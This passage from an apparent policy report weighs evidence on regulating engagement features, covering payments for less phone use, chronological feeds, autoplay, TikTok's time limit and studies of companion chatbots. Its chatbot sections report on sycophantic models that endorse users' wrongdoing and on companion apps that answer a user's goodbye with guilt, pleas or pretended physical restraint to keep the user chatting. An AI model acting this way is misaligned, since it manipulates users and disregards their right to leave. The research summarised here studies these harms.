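### Paying people to use apps less

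The closest equivalent to a tobacco tax on screen time is a 2020 experiment reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). About 2,000 American adults installed software that recorded their phone use. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which initially took up 153 of participants' 333 minutes of daily screen time.

For three weeks, one group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, so an hour on Instagram cost them $2.50 in lost earnings. Separately, randomly selected participants received a tool that let them set a daily limit for each app. When they reached a limit, the tool closed the app, and most could not reopen it straight away.

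| | Payment | Time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Change in daily use | −56 minutes (39%) | −22 minutes (16%) |
| Change towards the end of the study | −12 minutes, four to six weeks after payments stopped | −19 minutes, with limits still available |
| Time moved to other apps on the phone | none detected | 12 minutes a day |
| Change in well-being | +0.09 standard deviations | +0.04 (not significant) |

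Nobody can calculate a price elasticity like those for tobacco, because the apps are free and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. But people clearly responded to a price. The effect might have been larger without a cap on payments, which 13% of the group reached by cutting their use by more than three hours a day. It is less certain that a tax would work as well, because it would take money away, whereas this scheme offered a bonus.

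The bonus and the limits had different side effects. People earning the bonus do not seem to have moved to other apps. People with limits moved about half the time they saved to apps they were less likely to have restricted. They also reported spending about four more minutes a day on social media on other devices. If those reports are accurate, the limits reduced their total use by only about six minutes a day. Allcott and colleagues had no explanation for the difference between the bonus and the limits.

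The payment's effect shrank after the money stopped but did not disappear, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit. The researchers used this to estimate how much use comes from self-control problems, meaning use beyond what people would have chosen in advance. In their first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day, which the researchers treated as the direct effect of those problems. Habit then adds to it. An extra minute a day in one three-week period leads to about 0.34 extra minutes in the next period, 0.10 in the one after that, and so on, for a total of about 0.49. That extra use feeds the habit in turn, so the long-run effect is:

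24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

This is 31% of the time participants spent on the six apps. By similar reasoning, a charge of about $1.09 an hour would reduce use to the level people would choose for themselves. Both figures assume that use falls in proportion to price, and that the limits removed self-control problems and had no other effect. Gentzkow has done litigation consulting for clients including Facebook, but these results are unfavourable to the company.

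The benefits to well-being were small. A gain of 0.09 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The gain came mostly from better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment significantly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. After adjusting for the number of outcomes tested, even the gain from the payment is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

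Giving up a platform entirely does not seem to help much more. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) compare their result with two trials in which people deactivated their accounts. Four weeks without Facebook improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and five extra weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved it by about 0.05. For the average adult on social media, less use has brought a modest benefit at best, so the link between use and harm looks much weaker than for smoking.

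People differ widely, though. In the researchers' model, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The payment and the limits also improved an overall index of well-being and addiction two to three times as much for people who had wanted to cut down, or who had scored high on the addiction questions, as for others. A rule that changes the product for everyone would affect many people who have no problem controlling their use.

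### Replacing the ranked feed

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some consenting users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, instead of the usual ranked feed for three months. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), people who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about 21% less time than the ranked group (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports a fall of 73%, but that figure is how much more time the ranked group spent than the average user.

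Some of the time went to other apps. Joshua Tucker, one of the project's leaders, told Marketplace that people with a chronological Facebook feed used Instagram more, and people with a chronological Instagram feed used TikTok more. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, so it kept some of the attention that Facebook lost. Iyer puts the increase at 36% for TikTok and 20% for YouTube. For TikTok, that was 2.19 hours over the whole study, or only roughly one and a half minutes a day. For YouTube, it was 5.63 hours, or roughly four minutes a day.

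The chronological feed was duller than the ranked one, but it also changed what people saw. On Facebook, it showed them 43% fewer uncivil posts but 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, although both were a small part of the feed to begin with. Political attitudes did not change significantly. Plain packaging has no comparable drawback, because removing a logo does not change the cigarette.

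The project also tested a milder change on Facebook, hiding reshared posts. Time spent on Facebook fell from 73% above the national average to 64% above it, a drop of about 5%, and people did not significantly increase their use of other platforms. People switched to other platforms more in the trial that cut use more, but two trials are too few to establish a pattern.

Meta could not censor the results, and the project's outside observer, Michael Wagner, thought the studies were rigorous. But Iyer quotes him as saying that "Meta set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Jann had a similar worry about research funded by tobacco companies.

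More recent trials make it harder to predict what a new ranking rule would do. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged, as expected, and their political opinions became more conservative. But those who switched the other way showed no comparable effects, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), so removing the algorithm did not reverse its earlier effects.

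*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to re-order people's feeds with algorithms meant to reduce polarisation. Overall, people spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X, though one algorithm reduced time on X. If an outsider's algorithm can keep people on X for longer than the company's own, the existing feed was not maximising time spent. A regulator therefore could not assume that every change to a company's ranking will reduce use.

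Very small changes to a recommendation system can also affect use. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign on a video platform that altered at most one in 400 recommendations. Total use rose by about 2% that week and night-time use by nearly 15%, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks. An inspector can check plain packaging by looking at a cigarette pack, but could not detect a change this small by looking only at the screen.

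### Switching off autoplay

Autoplay is simpler to regulate because it is either on or off. On Netflix, the next episode starts after five seconds unless the viewer stops it. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports a trial with 76 regular viewers in the United States. Half switched autoplay off in their account settings for 10 to 17 days, and the rest left it on. The researchers analysed the viewing records that Netflix provides to customers on request.

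Switching autoplay off cut viewing by 21 minutes a day relative to the other group and made the average session nearly 18 minutes shorter. People took about 24 seconds longer between episodes, and the longer pause seems to have been enough for some of them to stop watching. The time between sessions did not clearly change.

Participants had watched about 50 minutes a day before the trial, so a cut of 21 minutes is very large for such a small change. Each group had only 38 people, so the true effect could easily be smaller. The researchers measured only Netflix viewing, and some participants may have watched something else instead.

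Substitution can also bias a comparison between versions of the same app. *SwitchTube* (2026) compares three versions of an alternative app for watching YouTube videos but did not measure how long people spent on YouTube itself. The paper suggests that people may have used the version most like YouTube less because they could go to YouTube instead. Low use of a product with fewer engagement features could likewise mean that people have gone back to the original.

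### Why people keep settings they dislike

Before the Netflix trial, 62% of participants disagreed that they liked programmes to play automatically, yet all of them had autoplay on. This shows that leaving a setting alone is poor evidence of liking it. The researchers had excluded anyone who had ever switched autoplay off, so the figure does not show how often people put up with a default setting they dislike.

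Netflix turns autoplay on by default, and customers can switch it off only through the website, although 92% of the trial's participants usually watched on a smart television. Earlier research had found that many customers may not know they can switch it off. Others may see no reason to, since 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix before the trial.

Time limits on phones are also little used, although most large platforms and devices offer them. Allcott and colleagues point out that this is partly because the tools are buried in menus. When the researchers guided people through setting limits, 89% chose ones strict enough to affect their normal use, and 78% still had such limits in the final weeks. The participants had volunteered for a study of their phone use, but in the initial survey only 23% had been moderately or very interested in setting limits. Making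 a tool easy to find seems to matter a great deal.

People also misjudge how much they will need a limit. Participants without the payment or the limits underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, even though the researchers had just told them how much they had been using their phones. A default limit would reach people who don't expect to need one, which is an argument for the adjustable default limits that Allcott and colleagues suggest governments could require.

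### TikTok's one-hour limit

TikTok has tried a default limit that asks users under 18 to enter a passcode to continue after 60 minutes in a day, according to KEYT. Kentucky later sued the company, and its complaint quotes internal documents about the feature. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that in TikTok's own experiment, the prompts reduced average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

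That is a fall of 1.4%, and left average use 47 minutes above the supposed limit. The complaint alleges that the feature was ineffective largely by design. It says that a TikTok executive, Zhu Wenjia, approved the feature only if its impact on the company's "core metrics" was minimal (Manila Bulletin, 2024). The company also planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers cut their use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. The company's first measure of the feature's success was public trust gained through media coverage, and its measures did not include reduced screen time.

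Kentucky's complaint presents one side's case, and the state chose which documents to quote. But the 1.5-minute figure comes from TikTok's own experiment, and the company had no obvious reason to understate the effect. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that, according to the complaint, TikTok did not return to the issue after seeing the result.

The tool that Allcott and colleagues tested cut use by 16%, more than ten times the percentage cut from TikTok's tool. This is probably partly because the participants in that study were adults who chose their own limits. But TikTok's tool is also easier to get past. It asks teenagers whether they want to continue just when they most want to, and lets them do so at once, whereas most people using the other tool had to wait or stop for the day.

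Even with the stricter tool, people cut their use by less than they had planned. The limits they set would have removed 53 minutes a day from their earlier use, but use fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because people extended the limits. The researchers randomly assigned whether participants could extend a limit immediately, after a wait of two, five or 20 minutes, or not at all. Comparing these groups would show how hard a limit must be to extend for it to work, but that analysis was still forthcoming in June 2026. A short delay might be enough if the temptation passes quickly, which is also the idea behind apps such as One Sec that make people pause before opening a social media app.

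A limit can increase use if it is too generous. The newsletter article *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes a series of experiments in which people who set themselves a limit spent longer on a task, such as browsing Pinterest for up to five minutes, than people with no limit. Only very low limits reduced the time spent. The tasks were brief, so the finding may not apply to daily use, but a teenager could conceivably treat a 60-minute limit as an allowance.

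Changing a default can therefore have a large effect or almost none. If autoplay starts switched off, a viewer has to look for the setting to turn it back on. A time limit interrupts people and offers them a way round it, so they reconsider it every day. A chatbot's memory feature could work either way. A company could comply with a law requiring memory to be off by default, but have the chatbot ask in every conversation whether the user wants to turn it on.

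Nobody has tested whether people would leave autoplay off if it were off by default. The Netflix experiment required one group to keep autoplay off and used a browser extension to check, so it measured the effect of the setting but not whether people would choose to keep it.

### Break reminders in ChatGPT

In August 2025 OpenAI began showing reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions (9to5Mac, 2025). The prompt asks whether this is a good time for a break, and users can ignore it, according to iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT Adds Break Reminders and Safer Mental Health Responses*. There seems to be no published randomised trial of these reminders, or of session limits or default settings in any AI chat product. Chatbot trials have varied other features, such as the bot's voice and the topic of conversation.

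TikTok's result suggests that a reminder people can dismiss in a tap will do little. OpenAI's incentives may differ from TikTok's, because long conversations use its computing power and do not automatically bring in more advertising. But OpenAI says it judges success by whether people come back, not by how long they stay. A reminder could shorten some conversations without affecting that measure, and someone who is emotionally dependent on a chatbot may return many times a day. A useful trial would have to record session length, total daily use, use of other chatbots and contact with other people.

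### From a trial to a law

Both groups in the Netflix trial watched more during the study than in the previous six months, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix, but viewing rose less in the group without autoplay. Without the control group, researchers comparing viewing before and after would have concluded that switching autoplay off makes people watch more. Researchers who studied plain packaging had no such control group within Australia.

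However, a trial changes the apps of its participants but not those of their friends. Participants with a chronological Facebook feed saw posts shared by friends whose own feeds were ranked, so the algorithm still influenced what reached them. If people use social media partly because their friends do, a rule for everyone would reduce use by more than a trial suggests. It might also do more for well-being, because someone who cuts down alone misses out on what friends are doing. Research by Bursztyn and colleagues, cited by Allcott and colleagues, suggests that many people stay on a platform for fear of missing out, even though they would prefer it not to exist.

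Trials can also mislead about substitution. When researchers changed people's Instagram feeds, those people could still switch to TikTok, which had its own ranked feed. A law that applied to every platform would remove that alternative, so fewer people would switch. But if the law covered only companion chatbots, people could still use general assistants for company.

Most participants had also used the product for years. The experiment on X suggests that turning off an algorithm for such people has a different effect from never exposing them to it. Supporters of plain packaging made a similar argument about teenagers who would grow up without seeing branded packs. Three months of a chronological feed or two weeks without autoplay cannot test that argument.

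Companies also have little reason to respond to a trial, because it affects few of their customers and soon ends. They would have more reason to respond to a law that cut use by a fifth. Under plain packaging, tobacco companies replaced pack colours with colour names, and TikTok's 10% threshold suggests that a platform would also look for ways to recover lost use.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns teenagers, since many of the proposed rules are meant for them. Allcott and colleagues, the Netflix researchers and the Meta project enrolled only adults. TikTok tested its time limit on teenagers, but the public learned the result only because Kentucky sued.

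## Studies of companion chatbots and their users

In the trials of feeds and time limits, people used an app as much as they liked and researchers recorded how long they spent on it. In most chatbot trials, researchers tell people how much to chat and then ask how they feel. So there is fairly good randomised evidence on which features make a chatbot appealing, but much less on whether those features increase use. Evidence on heavy, voluntary use comes mainly from surveys, and it is hard to tell from surveys whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots.

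Most of the trials also used general models such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps. This difference matters less because most people who turn to AI for company use general assistants. In a 2025 survey of 2,028 British adults, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose products.

### Simulated affection

Companion chatbots joke, claim to have feelings and show interest in the user's life. Such behaviour was known to be effective long before modern chatbots. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) describes a month-long study by Bickmore and Picard in which a computer agent deliberately tried to build relationships with people. This affected how much they liked and trusted the agent, and whether they wanted to continue interacting with it.

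In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of such behaviour as a drug trial varies the dose. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, that corresponds to seeking a relationship. By adding or subtracting this pattern while the model was writing, they produced five versions, from cold and formal to extremely warm. They randomly assigned each of the 2,028 adults from the survey to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

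After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. After the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because people found the warm versions slightly less engaging than they had at first and the cold ones more engaging.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. People felt 6 points sadder on average when conversations with the warm versions ended, and this difference grew over the month. Their interest in seeking AI companionship in future also rose by about 6 points. A single conversation had no such effect on the 1,506 people in a parallel trial.

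People preferred a moderately warm model, with appeal peaking at 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the unaltered model and 1 is the warmest version. A rule that made an effusive companion tone down its affection could therefore make it more attractive. The researchers put the typical model released in 2025 at 0.28, so companies could still increase appeal by making their models warmer.

The warm and cold versions had practically the same effect on health. After four weeks, emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health, which covers loneliness and social ties, by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a small average difference over a month.

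Averages can hide a minority who react badly, so Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, and estimated one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. They interpret the pattern as a sign of developing dependency, but they derived it from ratings of sadness and liking, not from any harm. The chat schedule was also fixed, so participants could not show dependence by chatting more.

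### Memory

Memory lets a chatbot ask how yesterday's job interview went, but the trials have found that it does little to build a bond with users. Kirk and colleagues gave half of their chatbots access to earlier conversations. Users noticed, rating these chatbots' memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the others. They saw the chatbots with memory as slightly more like a friend, but did not find them more engaging or likeable, and users' health did not change.

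In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions, another's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third's received no information about the user. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, although personalisation affected how they shared information and responded to advice.

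Five days or even four weeks may be too short for a chatbot's memory of its user to matter much. Someone who has confided in a companion for two years would lose far more by switching to a rival that knows nothing about them. Neither trial tested that or let people choose how much to chat.

Warmth can also partly substitute for memory in making a chatbot seem personalised. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points out of 100 higher for personalisation. If a law required memory to be off by default, a company could recover some of that impression with friendlier language.

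### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is common in general-purpose chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

A company can make a model sycophantic without meaning to. Developers usually show people several answers to the same question, ask which they prefer, and train the model to produce more answers like those. If people prefer answers that agree with them, this training makes the model more likely to agree. Kirk and colleagues point out that these ratings normally come from single conversations, and their own participants found warmth most appealing at first. A developer who relied on first impressions would have overestimated the lasting advantage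 of the warm versions almost threefold.

People seem to prefer chatbots that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

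*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. It found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and to repair the relationship. In the experiment where people chatted live, sycophancy lowered their willingness to make amends by 0.51 points and raised their likelihood of using the chatbot again by the same amount, though both figures measure stated intentions rather than observed behaviour.

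A longer trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is more informative about harm. They assigned 1,364 American adults to one of the three kinds of chatbot or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The neutral version resembled a plain pack. Ordinary models tend to agree with users, so the researchers had a second model remove any validating language from each of its answers.

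The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They were also almost as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. But they did not spend less time with other people, and their mood was no worse.

A difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, so that agreement would be most likely to do damage. The effect would probably be smaller in everyday conversations. Still, this is randomised evidence that a specific feature does some social harm, and the effect was not confined to people with few friends. The trial does not show whether removing sycophancy would reduce use, because the researchers set the number of conversations.

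### Emotional appeals at goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app, which gives the company a chance to keep them there. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot records, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

Researchers had GPT-4o play the part of a user on six companion apps, chatting briefly and then saying goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative.

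| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The often-quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including it lowers the average to 31%. The replies came after only four exchanges, so they were not limited to long-standing users. The audit does not establish whether companies wrote these replies deliberately or their models learned them from fiction and romantic role-play.

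The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received a randomly chosen reply. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the farewell | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
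|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint at something more to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that the bot needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. The paper's advertised increase in engagement of up to 14 times matches the number of messages, but time spent rose about sixfold at most. The most effective tactic added only 82 seconds. In a sample of conversations where people kept writing, 75% of users repeated that they were leaving, and many stayed out of politeness. Greater enjoyment did not explain why people stayed.

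The plea "I exist solely for you", which Bernstein uses as an example of the problem, kept people for the least extra time and made many want to stop using the app. The most effective reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", was much milder and did not make people significantly more likely to say they would leave the app. Market pressure may therefore discourage the most blatant tactics without regulation, but a rule against obvious emotional blackmail would not cover the most effective one.

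De Freitas and colleagues tested this reply again with 1,160 people and found that it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. But none of the experiments followed people beyond a single session. People who stay an extra minute and a half today could use the chatbot more next week, or less if they become annoyed. The experiments also didn't measure well-being, so the case against these tactics rests on people's right to leave when they want to rather than on proven damage to their health.

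### Messages that invite people back

An app can also send a notification hours later saying that the companion misses the user. Such messages could matter more than anything the companion says at goodbye, because they reach people who have already stopped chatting. Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of them, although companies could easily run one by switching the notifications off for some accounts.

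A small trial gives some idea of how many people keep using a companion chatbot when they no longer have to. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned some people to chat with a companion every day and others to play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group (22%) said they had continued the activity at some point, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group (62%).

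Evidently, not everyone who tries a companion gets hooked. But these people used one because researchers assigned it to them, so the results may understate how addictive companions are for people who seek them out. Testing nicotine only on people who had never wanted a cigarette would similarly understate its addictiveness.

### A trial that measured both use and well-being

The closest equivalent to a plain-packaging experiment would give people the same chatbot with or without an appealing feature, let them use it freely, and measure how much they used it and how they fared. A trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), comes nearest. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice,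 or an engaging voice with more expressive speech and more emotional responses. They also assigned participants to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters, or whatever they liked.

| Version | Average daily use |
|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 minutes |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 minutes |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 minutes |

People used the chatbot more when it had the appealing features. Daily use was about 10%, or 36 seconds, lower with the neutral voice than with the engaging one, which is the comparison most like removing the branding from a pack. The difference between voice and text was larger, but that may be only because speaking and listening take longer than typing and reading. Everyone had to chat for five minutes a day, so these averages largely reflect that requirement, and the differences might be larger if people chose how long to chat.

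Less use did not lead to better well-being. After adjusting for time spent, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people with text, and dependence was lowest with the engaging voice. Among the heaviest users, the neutral voice, rather than the engaging one, was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text. On this evidence, a rule that made chatbots sound flatter would have slightly reduced use without improving people's well-being.

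Adjusting for time spent chatting makes this conclusion less secure, because the voice itself affected how long people chatted. If longer use does harm, the adjustment removes part of the harm that the voice caused. A regulator would do better to compare the total effect of each version, including any effect through extra use. Another reason for caution is that four of the researchers worked for OpenAI, though the findings on heavy use were not good publicity for the company.

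### People who already use companions

The main evidence on people who choose companion apps comes from surveys of Character.AI users, who chat with fictional characters, simulated partners and invented friends. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 adult users in the United States, 237 of whom also shared their conversations.

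Only 12% said companionship was their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". Those who came mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users. The gap was about as large as that between single and partnered people in the same survey. It also appeared when the researchers identified companionship from users' own descriptions or from the shared conversations.

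Among people who used the chatbot mainly for companionship, those who disclosed more about themselves had lower well-being, whereas among other users they had slightly higher well-being. In human relationships, opening up usually goes with feeling better. One explanation the researchers suggest is that a chatbot cannot confide in return the way a person can (Stanford University, 2026).

A simpler explanation is that unhappy people have more to confide. Of the conversations with the most personal disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot is unlikely to have caused most of that. The result on confiding is also less reliable than the main one. It was clear when users named companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot, but not statistically significant when the researchers relied on users' descriptions of the relationship.

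The same team later tried to establish whether intensive chatbot use or lower well-being comes first. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so at the second survey, and those heavily engaged at that point had lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people in person.

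However, the amount of use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. The two were linked only through use at the second survey, when the researchers also measured well-being and time with other people. Someone who had lost friends during the year could have become unhappier and used the chatbot more, which would produce the same pattern. The indirect associations were also tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and heavy users were less likely to come back than light ones.

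### Evidence that companions help

Some randomised trials have found that companions relieve loneliness. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. De Freitas, who led the farewell study, had earlier found that companions help mainly because people feel heard. In that work, 314 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week.

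In another experiment covered in the review, people texted either a companion chatbot or a randomly assigned human peer every day, and texting the human reduced loneliness more. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given the human peers an advantage. In a six-week trial, college students who received a wellness companion had better emotional and general well-being than students who did not.

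These benefits deserve as much weight as the harms found in other trials, which were also small and short-lived. But they were found in people who used a companion briefly under researchers' supervision, or who used an app built for wellness. They do not show what happens to someone who spends every evening with a simulated partner on an app that earns money from engagement, or that engagement tactics are needed for the benefit. Flourish offers emotional support without any of the manipulative goodbyes the audit found on other apps.

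The surveys provide little evidence that companion chatbots make up for a lack of friends. People with few close contacts were more likely to use Character.AI for companionship, but among them, those who did so were no better off than those who used it for other reasons. Cigarettes have no comparable benefit, so even weak evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness makes a blanket restriction on them harder to justify than one on tobacco branding.

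### Two weeks without AI assistants

In another trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

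Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group. This is a small effect, similar in size to the improvement in well-being after four weeks without Facebook. People in the two-week group also reported seeing others in person more often, and were still less lonely two weeks after they could use AI again. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

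Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, not company. Some said that without it they had asked relatives or colleagues for help, for example with recipes or ideas at work. If that explains the result, rules on simulated affection would not address it, because the chatbot replaced human contact by being useful.

Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for those who gave it up for one day. In the one-day group, 26% missed the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Each of these factors could explain part of a small difference in self-reported loneliness.

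This finding does not necessarily contradict the trials in which companions relieved loneliness. Those trials compared talking to a chatbot with a video or a diary, neither of which can respond. Zhao and colleagues compared life with AI to life without it, in which people had time and reason to talk to one another. A chatbot could make someone less lonely for an evening and still slightly reduce how often people see their friends.

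### Whether more use does more harm

The more people smoke, the higher their risk of disease. No study has shown a similar dose-response relation for chatbots.

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day were lonelier after four weeks, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after adjusting for how they were at the start. But Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the version of the chatbot, not how long people used it. People whose month was going badly may have chatted longer, so this evidence is correlational even though the trial was randomised.

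Other results do not fit a simple dose-response relation. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the heaviest users gained no more from two weeks without AI than lighter users did, though they should have gained most if the amount of use caused the harm. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer did benefit more, but early adopters may differ from newcomers in other ways.

The Character.AI survey also contradicts the simple idea that heavier use goes with lower well-being. Among people who did not use the app mainly for companionship, more intensive use went with higher well-being. Companionship users had lower well-being than the others, but the coefficients that Zhang and colleagues report imply almost no relation between intensity and well-being within that group (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). The intensity measure includes questions about emotional connection to chatbots as well as time spent,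 so it does not measure only the amount of use.

None of the trials covers extreme use. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. The trials are also too small to detect rare outcomes such as the suicides that led to lawsuits against chatbot companies. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 participants would have about an 18% chance of including at least one such case, but a product with 100 million users would harm 10,000 people.

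## What happened when governments or companies restricted digital products

A government or company occasionally changes a digital product for everyone at once, as Australia did with cigarette packs. These cases can show how companies comply with a rule and how users get around it, which trials rarely show. But researchers seldom have a good comparison group, and the company usually keeps the best data to itself.

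Governments have mostly restricted access to digital products by limiting who may use them or when. Plain packaging did not restrict access to tobacco, so changes to the design of digital products are closer parallels. Companies have made most of these changes on their own, and researchers know much less about their effects than about the effects of access restrictions.

| Case | Kind of restriction | What researchers measured |
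|---|---|---|
| China: gaming hours for under-18s, 2019 and 2021 | access | playtime |
| South Korea: night-time gaming ban for under-16s, 2011–2021 | access | playtime, as players reported it |
| Australia: minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, 2025 | access | accounts, use, other activities, well-being |
| Character.AI: end of open-ended chat for under-18s, 2025 | access | apparently nothing |
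| Replika: removal of erotic role-play, 2023 | design | users' posts |
| OpenAI: reversal of a sycophantic update, 2025 | design | apparently nothing |
| OpenAI: withdrawal of GPT-4o, 2025–2026 | design | users' posts |
| China: rules on companion chatbots, 2026 | design and access | users' posts |

### Gaming hours in China

From November 2019, the Chinese government required game companies to limit under-18s to an hour and a half of online play a day, or three hours on public holidays, and to lock them out between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Players had to register and log in under their real names, according to *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*. In September 2021 the government cut the allowance to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

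The largest study of these limits is *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023). It used records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and track playtime. The records for 2019 covered about 7 billion hours of play by 2.4 billion player profiles. The study defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week.

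| | 11 weeks before | 11 weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles playing heavily in a given week, 2019 rules | 0.77% | 0.88% |
| Average weekly playtime, 2019 rules | 1.64 hours | 1.76 hours |
| Profiles playing heavily in a given week, 2021 rules | 0.44% | 0.59% |
| Average weekly playtime, 2021 rules | 1.29 hours | 1.51 hours |

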